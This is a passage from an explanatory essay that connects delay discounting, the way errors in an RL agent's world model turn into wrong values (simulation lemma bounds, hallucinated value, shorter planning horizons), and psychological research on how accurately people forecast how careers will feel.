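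They first checked this in data that Ballard and colleagues had collected from 1,382 people. Each person was given a sum between $20 and $2,000 and named the amount in a month that would be as good as having that sum today. Some people also had to justify their answer in two or three sentences. This made them more patient, especially about small sums, as if they already thought hard about large ones. Discount rates also varied less when the sum was larger or people had to justify their answers. But each person answered only once, so this was variation between people, and discount rates close to zero have less room to vary.

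A second dataset, from 1,284 Mexican students, provides a better test because each student made 27 choices. The noise model fitted these choices better than any of six alternatives, although it had only two adjustable parameters. Students chose more patiently and less randomly when the rewards were larger.

Gershman and Bhui then ran a new experiment with 221 people, who chose between 1 dollar now and a later sum averaging about 5 dollars. The later sums varied little for one group and a lot for the other. Under the theory, larger rewards should improve consistency less when sums vary a lot, and this is what they found (p < 0.05). However, an ordinary hyperbolic model fitted best this time. In that model, patience and consistency can change with the size of the reward, but noise is not included as a cause of either change.

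All these choices were hypothetical. Gershman and Bhui argue that real and hypothetical rewards usually give similar results, but people may put less effort into imagining money they will never receive. Losses are a more serious problem for the model. People often want to get unpleasant things over with, perhaps because they dread them, but the model implies that they should want to postpone them, because distance makes a bad event's value seem closer to zero. The model also doesn't explain why the magnitude effect can reverse for losses.

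### Where the explanations disagree

The three explanations make different predictions about the imagined event:

| | Feeling the reward in advance | Knowing that you have a future | A less noisy estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More vivid event | More patience, if the reward is in the scene | Little extra patience, if the event is already personal | More patience, if the details help to judge the reward |
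| Unpleasant event | No increase in patience, and perhaps a decrease | Depends on what the event means to the person | More patience, if it shows what would go wrong without the reward |
| Event unrelated to the reward | No effect | More patience, if the event is personal | No effect |

The best evidence for Kinley's explanation is that imagining events unrelated to the reward also makes people more patient. But the explanation doesn't easily account for why events connected to the reward have a larger effect. Imagining a personal event and imagining the reward may each increase patience, which would also explain the results of the two amnesia studies.

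The evidence on vividness is mixed. Rösch and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments with more vivid cues, and in *Imagining Events Alternative to the Present Can Attenuate Delay Discounting*, thinking about the future made people more patient only if they reported vividly living through the events in advance. Kinley found no such link, which is also a problem for the noise account, because earlier in his thesis he had modelled imagining as a way of reducing uncertainty, with more vivid imagery corresponding to less uncertainty. Researchers could resolve this by varying vividness and relevance in the same experiment. If people are previewing or estimating the reward, vividness should matter much more when they imagine spending the money than when they imagine a wedding.

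Imagining pleasant events increases patience more reliably than imagining unpleasant ones. The noise account doesn't predict this difference when the events are unrelated to the money. On that account, a clearer view of the future should make both good and bad prospects count for more. If the student imagines being unable to pay her rent in June, she should become more willing to wait for money that arrives then. One mechanism may not be enough, since Calluso and colleagues found separate effects of concreteness and feeling.

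Measuring how consistently people choose could be the clearest test of the noise account, because the other two explanations don't predict that imagining makes choices less random. Kinley's second experiment suggests there is plenty of randomness to reduce. At one or more delays, 200 of his 222 students had no clear point at which they switched from waiting to taking the money. Researchers could repeat each offer several times with and without an imagined event. If imagining reduces noise, people should contradict themselves less often after imagining.

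Even if the noise account passed that test, it would explain only why people are cautious about the future. On this account, a person's simulations are right on average, and she gives a distant reward too little weight because she sensibly doubts her estimate. That can't explain why someone confidently expects to love a job that will make her miserable. If the student leaves out the night calls every time she imagines being a vet, all her simulations will be wrong in the same direction, and imagining the job more clearly will only make her trust them more.

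## How errors in a world model pass into value

Suppose the agent in the ten-state corridor has learned the correct values, and its world model then picks up a mistake. According to the model, a door in state 3 opens straight into state 10, but in reality there is only a wall. One simulated step through the door sets V(3) to 0.9 × 1 = 0.90, and two more carry the error back to the entrance:

| State | True value | Value with the false door |
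| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

More simulation won't reveal the mistake. The three new values agree with the model, so every further simulated step produces a prediction error of zero, and the value of the entrance stays at 0.73. If a side passage at the entrance is worth 0.5, the agent should take it, but it will walk into the corridor instead.

A real visit corrects the error, though not all at once. The agent tries the door, hits the wall and stays in state 3 with no reward. Because V(3) is still 0.90, the update lowers the value of trying the door only to 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. But the visit also adds the wall to the world model, and five simulated collisions then bring V(3) back down to 0.48. If the agent had updated its values without updating its model, the next simulated step through the door would have restored the 0.90.

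The student who wants to be a vet may also mistakenly believe that good marks in biology guarantee a place at veterinary school. She will find out when she applies, but a mistake about what her tenth year in the job would be like could last much longer.

### Four sources of error

The false door is a wrong transition, a mistake about which state follows an action. A model can also predict every transition correctly but get the reward at the end wrong, especially in unfamiliar states, where the agent has no rewards to learn from. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to fill in the missing rewards. Some programs assign the lowest possible reward to anything they have never tried. A program called R-MAX assigns the highest until it has tried the action often enough. Given equally little data about the room behind the corridor's side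 door, a program of the first kind would avoid the room and R-MAX would head straight for it.

Hallucinated value arises when a simulated step ends in a state whose stored value is arbitrary because the agent can't reach that state or has rarely been there. The false door leads to state 10, a real state with a correct value, so it doesn't produce hallucinated value. If the door had led to a nonexistent eleventh state, V(3) would have depended on that state's initial value in the program.

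Choosing the option with the highest estimate can mislead an agent even if its model is right on average. Suppose ten careers would each be worth 0.5 to the student, and each of her estimates is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. There is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one estimate is too high, so she will almost certainly choose a career she overrates. She is only disappointed here because the careers are equally good, but if she had underrated a better career and passed it over, she would also be worse off. The cautious person in Gabaix and Laibson's model avoids this problem by moving each noisy estimate towards her prior before comparing them. Dyna-Q doesn't make this adjustment. Its update uses the highest estimated value among the actions in the next state, so it tends to pass overestimates back to earlier states.

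Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "planner overfitting" for plans that exploit a model's mistakes. Searching harder for a good plan can make this worse. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, cite work by Gao and colleagues in which the gap between predicted and true reward grew as programs optimized harder against a learned reward model. Timor and colleagues also prove that random errors in reward average out over many simulated runs, but a consistent bias does not.

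### When a wrong model still gives the right choice

An agent that only has to pick the best option doesn't need accurate values. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) gives a condition under which it will still choose correctly. Suppose a simulator misplaces at most 2 per cent of the probability at each of five steps, and the program that scores the outcome is off by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimated value of each option is then off by at most 5 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.15. In the worst case, the agent underrates the best option by 0.15 and overrates another by 0.15, so it is sure to choose correctly if the best option leads by more than 0.30. Otherwise, it can lose up to 0.30.

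Errors that affect every option equally don't change the ranking. If the student overrates every career by 0.2, she will still rank them correctly. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) proves more generally that the estimated values of two ways of behaving can both be far off while the difference between them is exactly right. It predicts that ranking is easiest between similar versions of one agent, which tend to visit the same states and so encounter the same model errors. Ranking should get harder after an agent has trained for a long time inside a model that no longer changes.

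This is a problem for the student, because she is unlikely to make the same errors about a career she knows and one she has never tried. She may know how dull her aunt's accountancy office is but have only a pleasant, incomplete picture of a veterinary practice.

### What the simulation lemma guarantees

In 2002 Kearns and Singh published the *simulation lemma*, which limits how far wrong a value can be if the model is nearly right. It uses two measures of error. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for any state. ε_T is the largest error in the predicted transitions, which is the sum of the differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each next state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent behaves the same way in the model and in reality, then

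|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/[2(1 − γ)²]

where V is the true value of a state and V̂ is its value according to the model. Suppose γ is 0.99, the rewards are exact and ε_T is 0.02. Moving 1 per cent of the probability from one state to another changes two probabilities by 0.01 each, so this model misplaces 1 per cent at each step. The largest possible value is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, for a reward of 1 at every step. The lemma allows an error of 0.99 × 0.02/(2 × 0.0001) = 99, which is hardly a guarantee at all.

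Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the lemma counts some errors more than once. It adds another 1 per cent of misplaced probability at every step, which comes to 200 per cent after 200 steps. But probability that the model has already misplaced can't go wrong again. After t steps, at least 0.99ᵗ of it is still in the right place, or about 37 per cent after 100 steps. This gives a better bound:

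|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/[1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)]

With the same numbers, the error can be at most 100 − 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 49.75. The difference between the bounds grows as the model gets worse:

| Probability misplaced at each step | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.75 |
| 2% | 198 | 66.4 |
| 10% | 990 | 90.8 |

Lobel and Parr's bound is tight, meaning that for some pair of world and model the error equals the bound. Imagine two rooms, one that pays 1 at every step and one that pays nothing. The agent actually stays forever in the room where it starts, but the model gives it a 1 per cent chance at each step of moving from the paying room to the other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the true value of the paying room is 100. In the model, each further step multiplies the expected reward by 0.99 for discounting and by another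 0.99 for the chance that the agent is still there. The total is 1/(1 − 0.9801) = 50.25, so the error is 49.75.

In this worst case, model error acts like extra discounting. The agent's γ is 0.99, but it values the room as if γ were about 0.98. If the trapdoor is real and the model leaves it out, the agent instead overvalues the room, expecting 100 and getting 50.25. Someone makes the same kind of mistake when they picture a long career without the small monthly chance of burning out.

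### Why a bound is not a forecast

The bound describes the worst possible arrangement of errors, and most errors do less damage. For example, a model that confuses two equally good rooms will have a transition error but no value error. Timor and colleagues tested a related bound in 525 simulated cases where each action had a single predictable result. The bound always held. The median error was about 29 times smaller than the bound on one set of problems and 286 times smaller on the other, but in the worst cases the error came within about 0.1 per cent of the bound.

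The bound also depends on the model's largest error anywhere, which Luo and colleagues point out is hard to measure. They describe another version that uses the average error in the situations where the agent collected its data. But this version adds a term for how far the agent's new behaviour departs from its behaviour while collecting the data, and that term will be large when the agent imagines acting very differently.

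Errors also matter more in situations the agent reaches often. *Memphis* (2026), which describes a simulator for testing AI agents, weights each error by that frequency. It separates errors in observed situations, such as a shop's stock, from errors in unobserved ones, such as a shop whose details the simulator drew from a plausible range. An agent that behaves differently from the one used to build the simulator may rely more on these invented details. The researchers did not measure the simulator's error at each step, so they couldn't use their bound to quantify the accuracy of an agent's score.

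### Chasing value in a place that does not exist

In work first posted in 2020, Aminmansour and colleagues built a test world called BorderWorld to isolate hallucinated value. It is a grid of 42 by 42 squares with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the centre. The agent can't enter the squares along the border. They gave the agent a model that was perfect except that it predicted steps from real squares into the border, and from one border square to another. They also set every starting value to 1.

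Real experience soon lowers the values of ordinary squares, but it can't directly correct the border squares because the agent never reaches them. With γ = 0.9, a square ten steps from the goal is worth 0.39. If that square lies beside the border, a simulated step into the border raises its learned value to 0.9.

The researchers compared versions of Dyna that simulated forward or backward and updated values over one step or several. The forward versions could update a real square's value from a border square's value. A one-step backward version that kept going could do the same, because it could simulate its way into the border and back. A multi-step backward version avoided this by scoring each imagined path using its predicted rewards and the value of the real square it led to. A fifth version also avoided it, because it took one step back from a real square and then stopped.

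Each version ran 30 times for 250,000 steps. The three that could update real squares from border squares improved a little and then levelled off. After 100,000 steps they had high values for real squares beside the border, and the agents headed there instead of towards the goal. The other two collected far more reward.

Aminmansour and colleagues designed BorderWorld to produce this failure, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. They therefore also tested the programs on three standard tasks, Catcher, PuddleWorld and CartPole. This time the programs learned their models from 100,000 recorded steps and began with random values. In Catcher and PuddleWorld, simulation made the three vulnerable versions do worse than a program that learned only from real steps. In CartPole, two of the three did better than that program. The multi-step backward version did well in all three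 tasks.

These results are weaker evidence about hallucinated value because multi-step backward updates also spread reward quickly, which could explain part of their success. The one-step version was equally safe from hallucinated value, but in PuddleWorld it did worse than using no simulation.

Letting the model keep learning during the task did not reliably solve the problem. The agent seeks out overrated states, and if it can get near one, the model receives new data and may improve. But the agent avoids underrated states, so the model gets no data that could correct it. For example, a student who imagines accountancy as unbearable won't take the summer job that might change her mind.

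### When planning less far ahead works better

An agent with a poor model can sometimes do better by discounting future rewards more heavily than the true γ does. Suppose the true γ is 0.99, and an agent can take a reward of 0.5 now or walk the corridor for a reward of 1. Using its model, the agent values the corridor at 0.99⁹ = 0.91, so it walks. But the model omits a 10 per cent chance of getting stuck at each of the nine moves between states, and the corridor's true value is (0.99 × 0.9)⁹ = 0.35. If the agent had planned with γ = 0.9, it would have valued the corridor at 0.39 and correctly taken the 0.5. If the model had been right, planning with γ = 0.9 would still have led the agent to take the 0.5, and it would have lost 0.41 by passing up a corridor worth 0.91.

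*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives another reason to look less far ahead. Looking further ahead leaves more plans to choose from, which makes it more likely that one looks good because of a mistake in the model. With γ = 0, only immediate rewards count, so barring ties a single plan is best whatever the model predicts about the future. As γ rises, more plans could be best under some possible set of transitions. A world with ten states and two actions has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, and by the paper's theorem at least 256 of these could be best if γ is high enough.

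If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's loss from planning with γ instead of the true discount factor, γ*, is at most

(γ* − γ)/[(1 − γ*)(1 − γ)] + [2/(1 − γ)²] × √[log(2SAΠ/δ)/(2n)]

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, Π is the number of plans that could be best at γ, and n is how many times the agent has tried each action in each state. The bound fails with probability at most δ. The first term is the loss from ignoring the future, which shrinks as γ approaches γ*. The second is the loss from relying on the model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data.

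Jiang and colleagues tested this in 1,000 random worlds with ten states and two actions. They built a model of each world from 5, 10, 20 or 50 random walks of ten steps each, planned in the model with different values of γ, and scored each plan in the original world at γ* = 0.99. The best γ for planning was often lower than 0.99, and it rose with more data. Arumugam and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment.

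They also calculated the best γ for such worlds according to the bound. With fewer than 50,000 samples, it was 0, which means no planning at all. Yet in the experiment, where the program had at most 500 steps of data, intermediate values of γ worked best. The bound correctly implies that poor models call for shorter horizons, but the horizons it gives are far too short.

Experience of similar worlds can also justify looking further ahead. In *POMRL*, Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022) studied agents that face a series of related tasks and use earlier ones to improve their model of the next. In a simple test, giving more weight to accurate prior knowledge reduced the agent's losses and raised the best γ. The student could similarly plan further ahead if she knew how the careers of several people with jobs and circumstances like hers had gone.

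### Remedies and what they cost

Keeping simulations short gives errors less time to build up. In the versions of the simulation lemma that Luo and colleagues review, the possible error grows with the square of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ). They say this is why some programs simulate fewer than ten steps at a time. But short simulations, such as DreamerV3's, rely more on the stored value of the state where they end. Stopping early doesn't help if that value is hallucinated. It also doesn't prevent the error caused by the false door, which takes only one simulated step.

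Updating backward from real states prevents hallucinated value from spreading, but it wouldn't remove the false door. Working back from state 10, the agent would still find state 3 among its predecessors and set V(3) to 0.90, because both states are real and only the step between them is false. A backward model trained on the agent's earlier behaviour can also give the wrong predecessors once that behaviour changes, because several states may lead to the same place and which is most likely depends on how the agent usually behaves.

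A penalty for uncertainty could keep the agent from trying the false door. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models on the same experience and measure how much their predictions differ. *When to Trust Your Model*, from 2019, uses a group of networks of this kind. Suppose one of five models contains the door and the other four contain a wall. Trying the door is worth 0.90 under the first model and 0.43 under the others, where the agent hits the wall and then walks on. The average is 0.52, which still beats the 0.48 for simply walking on. But if the agent subtracts the standard deviation of the five estimates, 0.19, the door's score falls to about 0.34, which is below 0.48, so the agent walks on.

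If the door is real, the penalty will keep the agent from ever finding out. Penalties make unfamiliar options look worse, which is sensible when a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to reverse. When trying something carries little risk, Sutton's bonus for neglected actions makes more sense. Penalties also miss errors that all the models share. If the student asks five friends what a vet's life is like, and all five got their ideas from the same television series, she learns little from their agreement.

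Other remedies are less direct. Aminmansour and colleagues review some programs that cut a simulation short where the model seems unreliable, or give uncertain updates less weight. Arumugam and colleagues made a program plan as if it would sometimes act at random, which makes it harder to find a plan that depends on one particular mistake in the model. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the model improved. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that because Lobel and Parr's bound is tight, further progress has to come from training models differently. Its method takes the agent's behaviour into account during training.

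Current programs can do better than the failures in Catcher and PuddleWorld suggest. Timor and colleagues count DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 as strong evidence that training in imagination can work on hard control tasks. Robotics researchers use it too. In *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2025), a learned model can still be wrong, but each simulation it generates branches off from a state a robot has actually visited. When the robot has to push a puck, the value estimates rise as its arm gets closer to the puck, so even a short branch can show whether a movement helps.

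### Which results carry over to brains

The false-door arithmetic should apply to any brain that uses simulated events to update one stored value from another. Selection affects anyone who picks the highest of several uncertain estimates without correcting for their uncertainty, even someone who simulates only when making a decision and stores nothing. People also collect less evidence about options they avoid, so they should be slower to correct values that are too low.

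The figure of 49.75 can't be applied in this way. It assumes a fixed γ, but people's discounting usually follows a different curve. It also requires the size of the model's error at every transition, which brain recordings don't provide. At most, we can carry over the general point that small, repeated errors can matter a great deal over a long horizon.

Applying the idea of hallucinated value to brains assumes that a brain stores a value for places it has never been, which may be false. A program has to start every state with some number, and the BorderWorld agents went wrong because they used this starting number as if it had been learned. Barron's volunteers seemed to work out a value for tea jelly by combining tea and jelly, which could give a wrong value but not an arbitrary one. To find hallucinated value in a person, researchers would have to show that an imagined outcome had a value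 unrelated to anything the person knew or felt about it, and that this value then changed the value of a real option.

Reverse replay after a reward resembles the safer, backward form of Dyna because it starts from a place the animal has actually reached. This doesn't show that the brain uses replay to limit the effect of model errors, since it isn't certain that replay changes values at all. Similarly, a person with a poor model of the future might do well to discount steeply, but this doesn't show that people discount steeply because their models are poor.

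Researchers could test whether model errors get stored in learned value by teaching volunteers a maze and misleading them into thinking that a door connects two parts of it. Half the volunteers would then rest while the others did a demanding task. Afterwards, the researchers would tell everyone that the door didn't exist and have them make choices too quickly to simulate much. If rest had trained the error into stored value, the rested group should be more likely to head for the door anyway.

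## How well people evaluate careers by imagining them

The student who wants to be a vet has a brother at medical school who wants to be a surgeon. When he imagines the job, he pictures himself tying off a bleeding artery under bright lights, then telling a frightened family that the operation went well. The scene makes him happy, so he expects the job to make him happy too. Psychologists call this an *affective forecast*, a prediction of how someone will feel if some event happens.

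The brother's scene is accurate, since surgeons do stop bleeding and reassure families. But suppose he would score an hour of operating at 0.9, an hour with patients in the clinic or on the ward at 0.5, and an hour of paperwork, meetings or waiting for an operating theatre at 0.2. If a surgeon spends 15, 20 and 15 hours a week on these, the average hour is worth 0.53 to him. He imagines only the operating, so he scores the job at 0.9. He could therefore overvalue the job even with a perfectly accurate model, whereas the agent in the corridor overvalued the entrance because its model contained a door that didn't exist.

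### Four ways a scene can mislead

In 2007 the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued that people imagine a future event and treat the feeling it produces as a sample of how they will feel later. The sample can mislead them because imagined events tend to be unrepresentative, stripped to essentials, cut short and taken out of context.

People build an imagined event from memories, and the memories that come to mind most easily are often unusual. In a 2005 experiment by Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson, people asked to recall any time they had missed a train tended to recall an especially bad one, which made them expect to feel worse if they missed another. The brother once watched a surgeon save someone after a car crash, and he thinks of this when he imagines the job. He doesn't think of the several routine hernia repairs he has also seen.

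He also imagines only the parts that define a surgeon's job. He leaves out standing for five hours with a sore back, writing up notes, and telling a patient who has eaten nothing since midnight that there is no bed for her. Together these take up much of a surgeon's week.

The imagined scene shows about a minute of an early success. He doesn't imagine the years of training before it, or his nine-hundredth gallbladder operation. People get used to both good and bad things, so the first moments of an event are a poor guide to how it will feel later.

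Finally, he imagines the operation while lying on his bed after a good lunch, but as a surgeon he might do it at four in the morning with a sick child at home. He also compares surgery with general practice while deciding, but he will rarely make that comparison once he is a surgeon. In another experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, people expected to enjoy crisps more if the alternative in front of them was sardines than if it was chocolate. When they ate the crisps, the other food made little difference to their enjoyment.

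Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe *focalism*, people's tendency to overestimate how much they will think about an event and to underestimate how much everything else will affect their thoughts and feelings. A football fan who imagines his team winning doesn't think about the deadline he will have at work that week. Similarly, someone who imagines being a surgeon can overlook the dinners, family time and household repairs that fill most of a surgeon's evenings.

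These omissions can also make a job look worse. *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* (Lench, Levine and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which people underestimated how much they would enjoy talking to a stranger. The brother may be leaving out the jokes in the changing room, which could be one of the best parts of his day.

### Professors before and after tenure

The best-known test of career forecasts, *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998), compared how assistant professors expected to feel after their tenure decision with how people who had been through it reported feeling. Assistant professors at American universities usually work for several years before the university decides whether to grant them tenure, a permanent post. Those who don't get it normally have to leave.

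The study surveyed current and former assistant professors at the University of Texas at Austin. Complete answers came from 33 of the 97 who had not yet had a tenure decision, 47 of the 92 who had received tenure in the previous ten years, and 20 of the 31 who had been denied it in that period. Everyone rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. Those who had not yet had a decision also predicted how happy they would be at various times after getting or being denied tenure.

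| Outcome and time since the decision | Predicted happiness | Reported happiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Got tenure, first 5 years | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Refused tenure, first 5 years | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Got tenure, years 6 to 10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Refused tenure, years 6 to 10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The assistant professors expected the decision to make a difference of about 2.5 points in the first five years. Among people who had been through it, the difference was only about 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The forecasts for the later years were about right.

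Only seven of the people refused tenure were in their first five years after the decision, so the study could easily have missed a real one-point difference. It also compared different people, and as Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge, those who would have been most miserable without tenure might have worked hardest to get it, so that those refused were mostly people who cared less.

In 2003 Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert avoided that problem by studying students whose university assigned them to halls of residence at random. The students expected to be much happier in a good hall than in a bad one, but a year later the two groups were about equally happy. They had thought mostly about how the halls differed, such as their location, and too little about what the halls had in common. The brother could make the same mistake when he compares surgery with general practice, by overlooking the patients,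 colleagues and tired evenings he would have in both.

Bad outcomes seem to cause larger errors than good ones. Gilbert and colleagues combined the tenure study with two others, on romantic relationships and an election. People overestimated how unhappy they would be after a bad outcome, with an average effect size of about r = 0.4. The effect size for overestimating happiness after a good outcome was between 0.02 and 0.12. Gilbert and colleagues think one reason is that people don't foresee how well they will explain away a disappointment. Before the 1994 election for governor of Texas, voters who opposed George Bush rated him 2.93 out of 7 and expected to rate him the same if he won. A month after his victory, before he had taken office, they rated him 3.60.

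If the brother fails to get a training post in surgery, he will probably find reasons to like general practice that he can't see now. He may still rank the two careers correctly even if he exaggerates the difference between them. But the exaggeration could make him give up too much for the one he prefers, such as a relationship or most of his thirties.

### What the question means

Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012) that the way researchers asked their questions had inflated these errors. An assistant professor who has just imagined losing her job may take "How happy will you be in general?" to mean how happy she will be when she thinks about losing it. Someone who lost a job three years ago answers a question about general happiness that doesn't mention the job. The two answers could differ even if both people understand their own feelings perfectly.

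To test this, Levine and colleagues asked 394 students with a preferred candidate how happy they would be if Barack Obama won the 2008 US presidential election. Shortly after he won, they asked some students how happy they felt in general and others how happy they felt about his victory. Among supporters of his opponent, John McCain, those asked about their general happiness felt much happier than they had predicted (an error of g = 1.44), but those asked about the victory were almost exactly as unhappy as they had predicted (g = 0.05).

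The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was also higher when students were later asked about the victory (0.89) than when they were asked about their happiness in general (0.30). The higher figure is less impressive than it sounds because it combines supporters of both candidates. Much of the correlation could come from students correctly predicting that they would be pleased if their candidate won and displeased if he lost.

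In another experiment, at least three-quarters of students who read the general question thought it was about their feelings towards the event. Levine and colleagues combined 84 studies of affective forecasting. People overestimated their feelings most when researchers asked about general happiness after a delay (g = 0.80), as in the tenure study. The average error was smaller when researchers asked about feelings towards the event after a delay (g = 0.37), and about zero when they asked about those feelings immediately.

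Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that the analysis left out studies that contradicted its conclusion, misclassified and miscoded others, and combined experimental conditions designed to have opposite effects. According to the answer by Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013), *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Wilson and Gilbert's corrections raised the error from 0.37 to 0.53 for delayed questions about the event, and from about zero to 0.50 for immediate ones. Levine and colleagues reject much of the recoding and point out that each of these averages came from only seven studies. They also report that leaving out the conditions meant to reduce the error did not change the main pattern, in which general questions after a delay produced the largest errors.

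Part of the dispute was about what counts as a delay. Levine and colleagues had one group read an article about a child's death and asked another group, who had read only a summary, to predict how bad they would feel after reading the full article. The predictions averaged 4.92 out of 9. Readers who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different, but those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.93. So people may predict their first reaction fairly well but greatly overestimate how bad they will feel two minutes later.

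The wording objection is a good reason to doubt the size of the error in the tenure study, but it doesn't show that career forecasts are reliable. The brother might correctly predict that he will feel proud whenever he remembers that he is a surgeon. But to choose a career, he also needs to know how he will feel the rest of the time, when he is thinking about a missing scan or his lunch.

### What people forecast well

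Lench and colleagues later separated several kinds of forecast. Before an exam, students predicted how they would feel two days after getting their grade. The analysis covered 643 students, and all ratings were on 9-point scales.

| What students predicted | Average overestimate |
| --- | --- |
| How strongly they would feel about the grade | 0.36 |
| How much the grade would affect their overall mood | 0.55 |
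| How often they would feel that way about it | 1.16 |
| How they would feel in general, using the usual question | 2.02 |

On average, students predicted the strength of their feelings fairly accurately. They were less accurate about how often they would have those feelings, especially the students who had most overestimated how much they would think about the grade. The brother could likewise be right about the thrill of saving a life but wrong about how much of his time it would fill.

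Individuals can also make large errors even when the average error is small. The errors in predicting the strength of feeling had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If they followed a bell curve, more than a third of the students were wrong by over two points. Some of that variation may come from how people use rating scales, but someone choosing a career needs to know about his own error more than the average one.

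The Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2025) concludes that people predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad. This helps with events such as winning a prize or breaking a leg, but less with a career in surgery, because the brother already knows that the job has good and bad parts and needs to know how good or bad it would feel overall.

Careers are probably harder to forecast than the events in these studies. Students have received exam grades before, and an assistant professor who gets tenure keeps a job she already knows. But the brother is trying to predict thousands of days in a job he has never done.

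### Forecasts are not stored value

These studies measure forecasts, which people work out when a researcher asks, rather than stored value. A forecast needn't match what a person is drawn to. For example, the brother could forecast that he would love the job and still never feel like opening the application form.

These forecasting errors still matter for the idea that imagination trains value. If someone rates surgery as a career by imagining its best minute, and their brain stores that rating, they will value the career too highly. The forecasting studies are fairly good evidence that such ratings can be biased, but they provide no evidence about whether the brain stores them.

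### Graduates who enjoyed the daydream

Research on daydreaming seems to come closer to measuring stored value, because it measures what people go on to do. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) distinguished positive expectations, which are beliefs that a desired future is likely, from positive fantasies, which are enjoyable thoughts and images of that future. Daydreams differ from beliefs about what is likely to happen (Oettingen, 2012), so someone can enjoy imagining a job he doesn't expect to get.

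Oettingen and Mayer asked graduates who were looking for work about their expectations and fantasies, then followed up two years later. Graduates with more positive expectations had done better, but those with more positive fantasies had sent out fewer applications, received fewer job offers and earned less. Positive fantasies also predicted less effort and worse results among students with a crush on someone, students facing an exam, and patients having a hip replaced.

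These graduates' behaviour doesn't suggest that they had learned value from a reward they hadn't earned. If imagining a good job simply raised its stored value, they should have wanted it more and sent out more applications. In the second corridor, simulated steps gave value to every state on the way to the reward, so the agent set off towards it.

The graduates may have left out steps when they imagined getting a job. Oettingen and Reininger (2016) describe positive fantasies as showing a wonderful future that comes easily and smoothly. If a graduate imagines her first day in a new office but not writing the application, the value of that day can't spread back to the application. This could explain why daydreaming didn't make the graduates try harder, but not why those who enjoyed it most tried less.

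One possible reason is that daydreaming is enjoyable in itself. Oettingen and Reininger say that fantasies let people enjoy the future now without satisfying the need behind them. Suppose an evening of daydreaming is worth 0.4 to a graduate and an evening of writing applications is worth 0.3. She will daydream, and each pleasant evening will make her more likely to do it again. The imagined reward would then teach her to value daydreaming, not the job.

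A graduate with poor prospects might daydream to cheer herself up, so her prospects could also explain both the daydreams and the lack of offers. Expectations, on the other hand, partly reflect what people know about their own chances. Kappes, Oettingen and Mayer (2012) cite ample evidence that students who expect to succeed do better at school, and some of those students must expect success because they have had it before. Experiments make it less likely that people's prospects fully explain these results. Kappes and Oettingen (2011) found that people had less energy after being led to fantasize about an ideal future than after imagining a less positive one.

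So the graduates' results are better evidence that a pleasant fantasy can reduce effort than that it trains the value a person assigns to a career. They needn't conflict with the experiments in which imagining pleasant events made people more patient, because choosing to receive money later takes far less effort than looking for a job.

### Seeing the dull parts

Employers can show people the parts of a job they would otherwise leave out when imagining it. In a *realistic job preview*, an employer tells or shows applicants or new staff what is unpleasant about the job as well as what is good. For example, a hospital might have a would-be surgeon spend one day on paperwork and cancelled operations and another in the operating theatre.

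Earnest, Allen and Landis combined research on such previews in a 2011 meta-analysis. Previews seem to slightly reduce the number of people who leave, and meta-analyses have generally found correlations below 0.1. Suppose half of new staff see a preview, and half of all new staff leave. A correlation of 0.1 would then mean that 45 per cent of those who saw the preview left, compared with 55 per cent of those who didn't.

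The effect may have little to do with forecasting. Earnest and colleagues' analysis suggested that previews work mainly by making people more likely to think the employer is honest. Staff may stay because they trust the employer, even if they are no better at predicting how the job will feel. Turnover is also a crude measure of forecast accuracy, since many people stay in jobs they dislike because they need the money.

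A preview might help the brother more because he hasn't committed yet. He could ask to follow a surgeon for a whole week, including the nights, and note how he feels every hour. With the hours and scores from the start of this section, his average for the week would be 0.53 instead of 0.9. He still wouldn't learn how the work feels to someone who is responsible for the patient, or who has done it for twenty years.

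### Asking someone who knows

He could also ask surgeons how they feel instead of imagining the job. In 2009 Gilbert, Killingsworth, Eyre and Wilson tested this approach with speed dating. Before a five-minute date, a woman saw either the man's photograph and profile or only a rating by another woman who had just had a date with him. Her prediction of how much she would enjoy the date was about half as far off when she saw the rating. Most of the women nevertheless thought the photograph and profile would be more useful.

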